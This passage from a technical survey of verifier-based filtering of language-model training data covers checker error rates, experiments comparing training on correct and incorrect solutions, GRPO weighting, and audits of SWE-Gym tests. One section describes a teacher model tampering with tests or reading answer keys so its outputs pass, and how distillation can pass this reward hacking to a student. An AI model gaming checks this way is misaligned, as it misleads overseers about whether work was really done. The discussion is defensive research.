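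Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong examples by (1 − β)/α, which is 19.6 for the ordinary test suite and about 2.5 for the judge. Halving the false positive rate α doubles this multiplier. False negatives matter much less. If the suite rejected 40% of correct outputs instead of 2%, precision at *c* = 30% would fall only from 89% to 84%. The developer would lose many good examples but could replace them by sampling more, unless the checker always rejects a particular kind of correct answer.

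An average over the whole set can hide this problem. Suppose a developer draws 16 samples for each of 500 easy problems, on which 60% of samples are correct, and 500 hard ones, on which 5% are. The ordinary suite accepts about 4,860 outputs for the easy problems and 770 for the hard ones. About 90% of all accepted outputs are correct, but only half of those for the hard problems are, and the hard problems supply only 14% of the set. Keeping at most four outputs per problem doubles that share to about 28% but lowers overall precision to about 84%, so a developer who uses a cap needs a better checker.

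Measurements on real test suites follow the same pattern. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tests for programming-contest problems, one from an existing collection, TACO, and the paper's own, HARDTESTS. It used official tests and contest websites to establish which programs were correct. For each set, the table gives the percentage of accepted programs that were correct.

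| Problem difficulty | TACO tests, 7B model's programs | HARDTESTS, 7B model's programs | TACO tests, GPT-4o's programs | HARDTESTS, GPT-4o's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (beginner) | 96% | 95% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 2 | 76% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| 4 or higher | 18% | 56% | 63% | 82% |

Both sets of tests were less precise on programs by the 7B model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, than on GPT-4o's, as the formula predicts for a model that is right less often. Precision also depends on the kind of mistake, because small tests don't catch slow programs. About 30% of the language models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of wrong programs by people.

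In one programming problem, the task is to sum the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on randomly generated trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. To catch such flaws, He et al. had GPT-4o describe flawed solutions to each problem and write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail. They computed the expected outputs with human-written solutions, and kept the tests only when two of those solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

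### Effects on trained models

A cleaner training set doesn't necessarily produce a better model, so a filter should be tested by training models with and without it. He et al. ran the comparison that best controls for problem difficulty. They sampled five solutions per problem from the model Qwen3-4B and kept the 4,989 problems that had at least one passing and one failing solution. In separate runs, they trained the same model on a passing solution to each problem, a failing one, or one picked at random.

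| Training examples | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |

The model trained on passing solutions scored 2 points higher than the one trained on failing solutions with one attempt per problem, and 5 points higher with ten. All three training sets covered the same problems. But the benchmark had only 105 problems, so each is worth about a point. On the first attempt, the model trained on random solutions also did worse than the one trained on failing solutions, which correctness can't explain, and all three trained models did worse than the original.

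Wu and colleagues tested filtering on agents. A teacher model attempted each task, and another agent wrote tests for the result, so the filter was a partial checker. The researchers trained one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model on all the attempts and another on only those that passed every test.

| Tasks | Attempts that passed | Trained on all attempts | Trained on passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
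| One codebase | 72.3% | 56.0% (35,100 examples) | 56.4% (25,400 examples) |
| Two codebases | 49.2% | 53.2% (7,100 examples) | 55.4% (3,500 examples) |

Filtering made almost no difference on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, it raised scores by 2.2 points with half the training examples. Each score is an average of six evaluation runs, with spreads of 2.1 to 3.3 points. If those spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the 2.2-point gap is about 1.4, so the gain is plausible but not firmly established, though filtering certainly reduced the amount of training.

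The choice of teacher affected the model's score more than filtering did. Wu and colleagues trained the model on two sets of agent recordings, neither of which they had filtered with tests. Its average score fell from 47.0% to 36.7% after training on the original public recordings, but rose to 52.1% after training on recordings of a stronger teacher redoing the recovered tasks.

A developer can also filter the prompts, keeping only problems the checker can grade. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for reinforcement learning with 462,000 questions from the web. They extracted short reference answers, had a teacher model answer each question twice, and discarded questions on which neither response matched the reference, leaving about 115,000. They then trained on the full and filtered sets, grading with either rules or a language-model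 judge that saw the reference solution.

| Prompts | Grader | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Rules | 45.4 | 3.3 | 25.9 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| Unfiltered | Judge | 47.9 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 29.5 |
| Filtered | Rules | 48.6 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 41.4 | 30.4 |
| Filtered | Judge | 47.9 | 3.8 | 26.9 | 41.4 | 30.0 |

Filtering the prompts moved the rules from the lowest average to the highest, but the judge gained only half a point. This is probably because rules can't match free-form answers, and the filter removed most questions that had them. The filter also removed questions too hard for the teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format.

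Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, filtered whole training environments. They checked a public collection of about 15,000 command-line environments against a rubric and found at least one quality problem, such as a weak verifier or a mismatched task description, in more than 60% of them. They removed these, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. Reinforcement learning on this smaller set produced score gains that were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than the gains from training on the full collection. The full collection's scores came from its developers' own report, and the filter removed very hard tasks as well as faulty ones, so better verifiers may explain only part of the difference.

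### Evidence against filtering

Two widely used open datasets from 2025 gave developers reason to skip correctness filtering. Ahmad and colleagues ran unit tests on 445,618 of their solutions and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on three selections from them.

| Training examples | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
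| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

A model trained on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, than one trained on the same number of passing solutions. On CodeContests the two scored nearly the same. Training on the full set gave the best results on both benchmarks, but that set was also three times as large. The failing solutions came from harder questions, so the failing and passing sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness.

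In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers and, for each of several filters, trained a model on 31,600 of the answers that remained. On mathematics benchmarks, models averaged 64.8% when trained on a random half, 61.4% on a half selected with GPT verification, and 65.6% on all 63,200. No filter clearly beat using every answer in mathematics, code or science, so they did not filter answers for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

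This experiment provides little evidence about exact verifiers. Its filters included a model's verdict, a text classifier, and rules about answer length and language, all of which can be wrong or remove useful variety. The same project filtered an earlier dataset with answer matching and unit tests, but that dataset differed from later versions in too many ways to isolate the effect of those filters.

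Yu and colleagues later tested the effect of answer correctness more directly. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and used Math-Verify to sort them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Models trained only on the incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base model. On broader benchmarks, the average gap was about one point.

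The models did not seem to be memorizing wrong answers. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 21.5 points on its training problems after training on incorrect solutions to them, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones.

Two limitations make the result less striking. Hard problems contribute more incorrect solutions, so the correct and incorrect sets again differ in difficulty. Rule-based checkers also often reject right answers, so the "incorrect" set needs an audit to determine how much of it was actually wrong.

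Other tests also suggest that incorrect solutions can be useful training data. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training on 50 incorrect solutions improved a base model's reasoning about as much as training on 50 correct ones, though the test was very small. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that solutions written by a stronger model could be better training data than correct solutions written by people, even when the stronger model's final answers were wrong. The paper's explanation is that the model-written text was closer to what the model being trained would write itself.

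### What could reconcile the results

Filtering underrepresents hard problems, because a problem with no accepted output drops out of the training set and one with few accepted outputs loses most of its weight. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested a remedy in which the researchers inserted hints into a teacher's reasoning when it stopped making progress, so that the attempt could continue. A student model scored 60.6% on AIME problems before training and 59.9% after training on the 768 solutions that the teacher had found unaided. Training on two filtered sets that included hinted attempts raised the score by 4.6 and 4.3 points.

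Filtering can also make the remaining examples less varied. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out attempts at problems) with the 421 that had correct answers. The standard deviation of their lengths fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300, because the filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. A model trained on all the traces adjusted the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, but the model trained only on correct traces largely didn't. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that filtering by difficulty and length lowered scores, and also attributes this to lost variety. Those filters didn't test correctness, so the result shows only that removing examples can itself lower scores.

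Unchecked data can add variety to a training set. Yeo and colleagues compared fine-tuning on checked mathematics solutions with fine-tuning on a mixture in which about half the examples were unchecked answers to web questions. The mixture raised the average score on four benchmarks from 27.9% to 30.8%. Most of the gain came from a general-knowledge benchmark, on which the score rose from 32.0% to 41.7%. Fine-tuning on the unchecked web data alone gave an average of 26.3%.

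Failed attempts often contain useful reasoning too. A model can break a problem into sensible parts, check its work and then make an arithmetic mistake in the last line. Yu and colleagues argue that student models in these experiments mainly learn how to organize a long solution, and that a local mistake does little to interfere with this. When they had only 512 correct solutions, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

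This explanation applies best to distillation, where the teacher's text contains habits the student lacks. A model that trains on its own outputs already has the habits they contain. Without a filter, the expected first training update is zero, because the model already produces those outputs at the rates at which they appear in the data. Information about which outputs are better has to come from the filter. This may be why correct solutions worked better when He and colleagues trained a model on its own outputs, while correctness made little difference in several distillation experiments.

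### Filtering compared with GRPO

Like filtering, GRPO trains a model on its own outputs, using a checker's results. Let *s* be the share of outputs to a problem that the checker accepts. If the developer draws many samples and the checker gives a reward of 0 or 1, the first update in either method pushes *s* upward for each problem, but the two methods give that push different weights.

| Method | Weight on a problem | When *s* = 5% | When *s* = 60% |
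|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every accepted output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the same number per problem | 1/s | 20 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | 1/√(s(1 − s)) | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. Keeping the same number of outputs per problem gives the hard problem 12 times the weight of the easy one, while GRPO gives it a little over twice as much. Any method that favors problems with low acceptance rates also gives more weight to the examples most likely to be false positives.

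This calculation leaves out GRPO's clipping rule and penalty, and it covers only the first update. After that, GRPO trains on fresh samples, which gives it the same advantage over basic filtering that online filtering has.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems. With HARDTESTS as the reward, the model solved 39.4% of benchmark problems in one attempt and 64.8% within ten, compared with 36.0% and 60.0% after filtering with HARDTESTS. With the weaker TACO tests as the reward, GRPO reached 37.0% and 57.1%, so its ten-attempt score was lower than that from filtering with HARDTESTS. GRPO and filtering used different selections of problems and different amounts of compute, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The two GRPO runs used the same problems and settings, so comparing them shows the effect of the tests more clearly.

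### Right answers with bad reasoning

A final-answer check accepts flawed reasoning more often when the answer format makes guessing easy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If 30% of sampled solutions are sound and the rest amount to guesses, only 63% of the accepted solutions are sound. If 5% of sampled solutions are sound, only 17% of the accepted ones are. When the answer is a three-digit number, lucky guesses are rare, and most false positives come from partly valid work or mistakes that cancel out.

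Many reasoning errors lead to a wrong answer, so a final-answer check can catch them. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that two researchers sorted 601 traces with wrong answers by hand and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. Because the sample was selected for wrong answers, it couldn't show how often a flawed trace ends in a correct answer.

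The alternative to outcome filtering is process filtering, which checks the steps as well as the result. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when the developer wants the reasoning itself to be sound or when the correct answer is easy to guess. Programs can check some steps, such as lines of a Lean proof or intermediate calculations, but most written reasoning needs a learned grader, which adds errors of its own.

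Filters for agent tasks can sometimes keep partly successful examples. Wu and colleagues built sessions in which a simulated user makes several requests and tests follow each one. They removed failed rounds from the end of a session and kept the session if at least two rounds passed. They also kept earlier failures that the agent later repaired, which occurred in 69.6% of the 3,079 sessions. A filter that required every round to pass would have discarded these examples. When they generated sessions without the tests and the feedback based on them, the score for completing consecutive requests fell from 21.0% to 18.8%.

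### Bad habits that pass the filter

A student can learn unwanted behavior from examples that contain it, even if most of each example is good. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, students that saw more hints during training tended to give themselves more hints and repeat themselves more when tested. Removing 219 traces that had the strongest hints but made no progress mainly helped the students finish their answers.

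Those experiments concerned hints, but the same mechanism could pass on reward hacking through distillation. Suppose a teacher solves a hard coding task honestly in 5% of attempts and tampers with the tests in 1%. An otherwise perfect test suite accepts both, so one in six accepted examples contains tampering. If the teacher can't solve the task honestly, every accepted example contains it. A developer who only checks whether the tests pass will train the student to imitate this behavior.

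A low overall exploit rate is therefore little reassurance. The developer needs to search the accepted traces for edits to test files, reads of the answer key and special cases that match the tests, starting with the problems with the lowest acceptance rates. It's also safer to run the final check in a fresh environment with a clean copy of the tests. The number of bad traces it takes for a student model to start copying them probably depends on the model and the behavior, and neither the hint experiments nor the calculation establishes a safe number.

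### Repeated rounds of filtering

Developers often repeat the procedure by sampling from the trained model, filtering again and training again. Without outside information, such as a verifier's judgments, this can lead to model collapse, in which the model loses rare but valid answers and accumulates errors. In the simplest case, where the trained model reproduces its training set perfectly, one round of filtering improves the share of correct outputs if the verifier accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones, which is equivalent to a Youden's index above zero.

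Further rounds may not help. Suppose a developer uses the test suite with 5% false positives on a problem where 5% of samples are correct. After one round, 51% of the student's outputs are correct. If the test suite's mistakes were random, a second round would raise this to about 95%. But a test suite usually gives the same verdict on the same program every time, so the wrong programs that passed in the first round will pass again. The false-positive rate on the student's wrong outputs is therefore nearly 100%, up from 5% in the first round, and precision stays at 51% however many times the developer repeats the process.

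Real student models don't copy perfectly, and they can find better solutions by generalizing across problems. The calculation still shows why a developer should remeasure the error rates after each round and add new tests rather than rerun the old ones. A filter also can't recover a valid kind of answer that the model has stopped producing. Keeping earlier examples, human-written work or another model's outputs in the training mixture helps preserve those answers.

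### When an exact filter is worth its cost

An exact filter is most valuable when a model trains on its own outputs and those outputs are usually wrong, but correct often enough to supply examples. At a 5% success rate, a developer needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one correct output, and at a 1% success rate, 299. If the model never succeeds, filtering can't produce a training example, and the developer needs hints, a stronger teacher or easier problems.

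The case for filtering is weaker when a strong teacher already solves most of the problems. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering then saves training time more than it improves the model. If the filter would remove most of the hard problems, the developer may do better to draw more samples for them or to keep some failed attempts that contain useful work. Keeping failed attempts suits distillation better than training on a model's own outputs, and it's a poor choice when the attempts contain behavior the developer doesn't want the student to copy.

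Checks can be inexpensive. Generating tests for HARDTESTS cost about $0.23 per problem in model fees, or roughly $6,100 for all 26,600 problems. These figures exclude engineering time and the cost of running the tests, and the test generation relied on correct solutions that people had already written. Where no such solutions exist, or each check needs a fresh software environment, the developer can run a small trial first.

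A fair test of a filter uses problems that have both accepted and rejected outputs, and trains on equal numbers of each from the same problems. It should also include a run on all the outputs, because a filter can improve the average example but leave too few examples. The developer should report results on hard problems separately. The developer should also repeat the runs, because several of the gains from filtering are no larger than the variation between runs.

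## Telling bad data from failed training

If a model does no better after training on filtered examples, the examples may have been wrong, or they may have been right and the model failed to learn from them. The developer needs a better filter in the first case, and may need a different learning rate, more steps or easier problems in the second. A developer who misjudges the cause can spend weeks repairing the part that already works.

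If a model performs poorly after training on examples accepted by an exact verifier, the developer can rule out incorrect examples and concentrate on the training. With a learned grader, either the data or the training could be at fault, because the grader may have accepted wrong examples. Scoring the set again with the same grader wouldn't reveal them, since it would mostly give the same results.

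A learned grader can also hide an improvement when a developer uses it to score the trained model. If a share *c* of the outputs is correct, a grader with false-positive rate α and Youden's index J accepts a share α + Jc, so the measured gain is J times the true gain. With a J of 0.5, a true gain of 10 points looks like 5. With a J of 0.04, the upper limit for the judge in Cai and colleagues' test, it looks like 0.4 points, which few tests could detect.

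### Five checks

A developer with an exact verifier can narrow down the cause in five steps. The first four need no further training.

1. **Rescore the training set.** The developer runs the verifier on the examples exactly as the training software receives them, because damage can occur after filtering. Cutting long solutions to a fixed length, for instance, often removes the answer. For the model described in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), the developers shortened the reasoning from its end and kept the answer whole. They had also seen models make things up after training on the endings of mechanically cut text.
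2. **Score the trained model on its training prompts.** A low score means that the model hasn't learned even what it was shown. The verifier should compare outputs with the truth rather than with the training labels, since a model can match wrong labels perfectly.
3. **Score held-out prompts.** It helps to use two sets, one of new prompts from the same source as the training data and one from the test that the developer cares about.
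4. **Sample the untrained model many times on each prompt.** If it sometimes succeeds, the task is within reach. If it never does, the task may be too hard or the checker may be rejecting correct answers.
5. **Train on matched sets.** The developer trains copies of the same model on verified, unverified and deliberately corrupted examples, with the same prompts, number of examples and training settings, and repeats each run with several random seeds.

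The number of samples matters in the fourth step. If a model fails a task eight times out of eight, its true success rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures in 256 attempts, the upper limit is 1.2%. Even at a 1% success rate, a group of 16 outputs has only a 15% chance of containing a success for reinforcement learning to use.

In the fifth step, similar scores don't show that the training is broken if the corrupted set differs from the verified one only in its final answers. Yu and colleagues' distillation experiments, described earlier, showed that students can learn almost as much from a teacher's incorrect solutions as from its correct ones. Pairing each problem with the solution to a different problem is a harsher test, because it keeps the style of the solutions but removes their connection to the problem.

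### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model to solve timetable puzzles. The developer trains it on 20,000 solutions that a program has checked against every rule and accepted. On 1,000 held-out puzzles, the model's accuracy rises from 12% to 13%.

The change is too small to distinguish from chance. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the difference, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. So far, the developer knows only that training didn't produce a large gain. The table shows what each further result would rule out.

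| Check | Possible result | What it rules out | What could still explain the 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the 20,000 examples | All pass | Wrong timetables in the training data | Training problems, or correct examples that don't help |
| | 14,000 pass | Nothing yet | Damage between the filter and the training software |
| Score the training prompts | 14% correct | Memorization of the examples | A poor learning rate, too few steps, a format error, or puzzles that are too hard |
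| | 96% correct | Failure to learn the examples | Memorization, or examples that are too narrow |
| Score new puzzles from the training source | 90% correct | Pure memorization | A difference between the training puzzles and the test |
| | 13% correct | A skill that carries over to new puzzles | Memorization |
| Draw 256 samples per test puzzle from the untrained model | At least one success on 80% of puzzles | Most test puzzles being out of reach | A training problem or unsuitable examples |
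| | No success on 80% of puzzles | A high success rate on those puzzles | Puzzles that are too hard, or a fault in the puzzles |
| Train on matched sets | Verified, unverified and corrupted sets all give 13% | Wrong examples as the main cause | Training that doesn't respond to the content of the examples |
| | The sets give 13%, 9% and 3% | Training that ignores the content | Correct examples that are too hard, too narrow or too few |

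If all the examples pass, and the model solves 96% of the training puzzles and 90% of new puzzles from the same source, then the training has worked. The most likely explanation for the 13% is that the test puzzles are different. Perhaps the training timetables had five classes and the test timetables have twelve. In that case the developer should generate larger timetables, and changing the learning rate would probably waste time.

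If the developer had only a learned grader that tended to overlook double-booked rooms, the model could learn to ignore the rule against double-booking. The grader might still give it the same scores as before, 96% on the training puzzles and 90% on new ones, even if many of the model's timetables were invalid. The developer could no longer conclude from these scores that the examples or the model's answers were correct, and would need people or another reliable method to check a sample of the timetables.

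### What correct labels leave open

Correct examples can still be useless for a particular model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, point out that a problem can be out of reach for one model, useful for a second and already easy for a third. A difficulty rating is therefore incomplete without the model, the number of samples and the checker used to produce it. They also note that adding examples to a data set doesn't broaden its coverage if they all come from the same source and pass through the same filter. A verifier that tests one example at a time can't detect this.

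A correct answer can also come with unsound reasoning. Li and colleagues caution that a long solution may rationalize an answer that the model reached in some other way. A model that learned unsound explanations might do well on the training timetables and worse on harder ones. A model trained on puzzles that are too narrow might show the same pattern, so someone has to read the solutions to tell these cases apart.

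A format mismatch can make a successful training run look like a failure. For example, the training examples might put the answer in a box while the grading software extracts it from the last line. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can by itself change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. This is one of the easiest explanations to test, because the developer can read a few dozen rejected outputs and count how many contain a correct answer that the software failed to find.

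The filter may also have rejected correct examples that the model needed. Rescoring the training set can't reveal these false negatives, because they are no longer in it. Losing correct examples does the most damage on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. A training set filtered this way could be almost free of wrong answers and still contain little that the model couldn't already do. To check for this, the developer has to sample the rejected outputs, as in the audits described earlier.

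### Plateaus during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model may improve at first and then plateau. ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model from Zyphra with 8 billion parameters, of which about 0.7 billion are active for each token. Washbourne and colleagues report that they could usually trace a plateau in its training to one of three causes: prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible within the allowed response length, or faults in the data or the verifier that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning. This summarizes their experience, and they didn't test it with controlled comparisons.

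They also found that verifier errors mattered more as the model approached the ceiling of a task, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. A group of 16 correct outputs normally gives no training signal, but if the checker wrongly rejects one, that output gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26, so the group's entire signal comes from the error. Such groups would have been a small part of the total training signal when the model was weak, but near the ceiling they can make up much of it.

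To keep prompts useful, Washbourne and colleagues removed easy ones between the major stages of training, using the current model to measure difficulty. In a stage with 400 puzzle generators, they first set each generator to a difficulty at which the model succeeded about half the time. The software then raised the difficulty when more than 70% of the attempts in a group succeeded and lowered it when none did. This works best with a reliable checker. If a generator's checker rejects every correct answer, the software will keep making the puzzles easier without raising the measured success rate.

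Training can plateau for reasons unrelated to the data. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate outputs and another to update the model, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This problem was worse in ZAYA1-8B because each layer sends a token to one of 16 subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can send the same token to different experts in the two programs. Washbourne and colleagues say such mismatches tend to cause slow learning, instability at high learning rates or plateaus, rather than an immediate collapse. A developer could easily mistake these symptoms for signs of bad data.

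Rescoring examples can't detect the mismatch between the generation and training programs. Washbourne and colleagues instead plotted the two programs' probabilities for each token against each other. To fix the mismatch, they increased the numerical precision of some operations, recorded which expert handled each token during generation, and made the training program use the same expert. The probabilities then matched almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.9996, and high learning rates that had been unstable became usable.

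### When a task is never solved

When a task is never solved, it may be too hard, or its checker may be rejecting correct answers. Developers often assume the task is too hard and drop it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often checkers reject correct answers in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 software tasks for training coding agents. The paper is also an unusually direct test of whether better labels produce a better model.

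Each SWE-Gym task consists of a software project, a written report of a problem (an issue), and tests taken from the real project's fix. The agent sees the issue but not the tests. SWE-Gym checked that the original fix passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them. This shows that a solution can earn the reward, but not that every correct solution will.

Zhang and colleagues looked for tests that demand something the agent couldn't have known. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine each condition in the tests that a fix must newly satisfy. If either model suspected that a condition could reject a correct fix, coding agents based on both models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed in the suspect detail. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading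 of the issue. In 374 cases, the models reviewed each other's fixes and debated the result, mostly because they had disagreed or were unsure.

Of 2,001 tasks that went through this process, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. One task in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, was to add a warning that a feature would be removed. The issue didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight samples in one training group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO would have given the two that passed an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, which rewards recalling a sentence rather than fixing the software.

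The errors were much more common in tasks that the model never solved. Zhang and colleagues drew eight samples per task from Qwen3.5-9B and examined 512 of the original tasks. Of the 77 tasks that the model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, a fault the researchers couldn't repair by clarifying the issue. The same was true of 20% of the 435 tasks that the model solved sometimes but not always.

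As calculated above, eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the never-solved tasks in the wider pool that the 512 came from and drew 16 more samples for each, with a larger budget per attempt. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those that the model now solved at least once. With labels that people had assigned in an earlier study, the figures were 61% and 21%.

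The researchers tested the diagnosis more directly by adding the missing requirement to an issue and sampling again. In one task, the tests required an error message that the issue didn't mention. The model solved the original version in none of eight attempts, but solved it in seven of eight after they added one sentence giving the message. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1, while it didn't change on 92 unaltered tasks that they measured again. Some of that rise may come from the added text making the tasks easier as well as fairer, since a requirement can hint at where the fix belongs.

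### What better labels did for training

Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, using three random seeds per set. The original and audited sets each contained 77 never-solved tasks, and the untrained model passed about half the attempts in both (48.3% and 49.8%). For the third set, they replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with tasks the model sometimes solved, a common shortcut for cleaning training data. The fourth was the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong fixes. They evaluated the trained models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro tasks from software projects outside the training data.

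| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks without the never-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the one trained on the original tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks produced no gain, while the same method with better labels raised the score by 2.4 points. A developer who saw only the first result might have blamed the training method.

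Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. GRPO gets no training signal from a task when every attempt fails, so most of the faulty tasks this filter removes were doing little harm. The filter keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which made up 17% of the original tasks and supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts from which GRPO could learn. It would have removed 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the faulty-task groups that affected the model.

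The evidence against this filter is weaker than the evidence for the audit. One of the three runs trained on the filtered set did unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 5.7 points below the untrained model. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4 but below the audited set's 3.9.

The audited set's advantage was also measured with only three seeds. On each benchmark, some runs on original tasks beat some runs on audited ones. But averaged over the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run, and the difference on each benchmark was still at least 1.4 points whichever single run the researchers left out. They studied one model, one collection of tasks and one training method, and trained for only 80 steps, so a larger model or a longer run might respond differently.

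Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a rewritten issue, so the gain came mainly from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The audited set had fewer tests that rewarded the wrong things, and its never-solved tasks were more useful because the model could learn to solve some of them during training. The runs also can't show how much each of these two changes contributed to the gain.

Language models also decided which alternative fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect test conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed that the issue or the code left the matter open in 33. They upheld all eight from never-solved tasks, but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved ones. The 20% figure for sometimes-solved tasks may therefore be too high, and the true gap between the two groups larger. If only errors that both models confirmed are counted, the shares are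 68% for never-solved tasks and 13% for sometimes-solved ones.

The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in language-model fees. A cheaper version might do nearly as well, since a single rating made without running any code matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks chosen by a single rating gives the same benefit.

### Wrong fixes that earned the reward

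The tests in SWE-Gym also accepted many wrong fixes. Zhang and colleagues counted a passing fix as wrong only if both language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed the error. The script had to run and show the fix breaking something that the original code and the real fix both handled properly. By this standard, 26% of 1,854 passing fixes to the audited tasks were wrong, and another 37% were undetermined. These false positives were common at every level of difficulty, unlike the false negatives.

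The researchers turned their scripts into 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of fixes from training, the new tests caught a quarter of the wrong ones. Adding these tests lowered the average training reward on the affected tasks by about 13 points, which might look like a worse training run. But when the researchers applied the same tests to fixes from the earlier runs, the reward for those fixes fell by about as much. The model had hardly changed, and more of its fixes failed because the tests were stricter.

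Scores on the held-out benchmarks didn't change detectably, but false positives may still be harmful. The new tests missed most of them, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong fixes, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong fixes might have received the same score.

Training reward was also a poor guide to the other sets. It was highest on the original tasks without the never-solved ones, at 60.6%, compared with 57.8% on the audited tasks and 52.1% on all the original tasks. The suspect labels determine the reward, so a rising reward can't show whether they are right.

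### Wrong labels drawn from the model's own errors

Training reward can be even more misleading when the labels repeat the model's own mistakes, as could happen if a developer trained a model using its own answers as the answer key. An earlier study reported that such training worked surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with its own wrong answers as labels scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct labels.

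In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of that study's supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the answer. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list other valid answers, compared the labels with them, and had GPT-5 judge the remaining cases. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They found no judging errors in a final random sample of 100.

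They then trained the model with GRPO on correct labels, wrong labels and random numbers, and in a fourth run rewarded any output that put an answer in a box. The model trained on wrong labels scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics problems than the one trained on correct labels, and no better than the one rewarded for boxing any answer. The model trained on random numbers did worse than it had before training.

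The average training reward was 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give and so were easy to match. A developer watching only the reward would have preferred the worse data, which is why the second check above compares the model's answers with the truth.

With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels still scored higher than it had before training. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Training had made the model more consistent, perhaps mostly in how it presented its answers, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Scoring several attempts per problem can therefore reveal damage that doesn't show up with one attempt.

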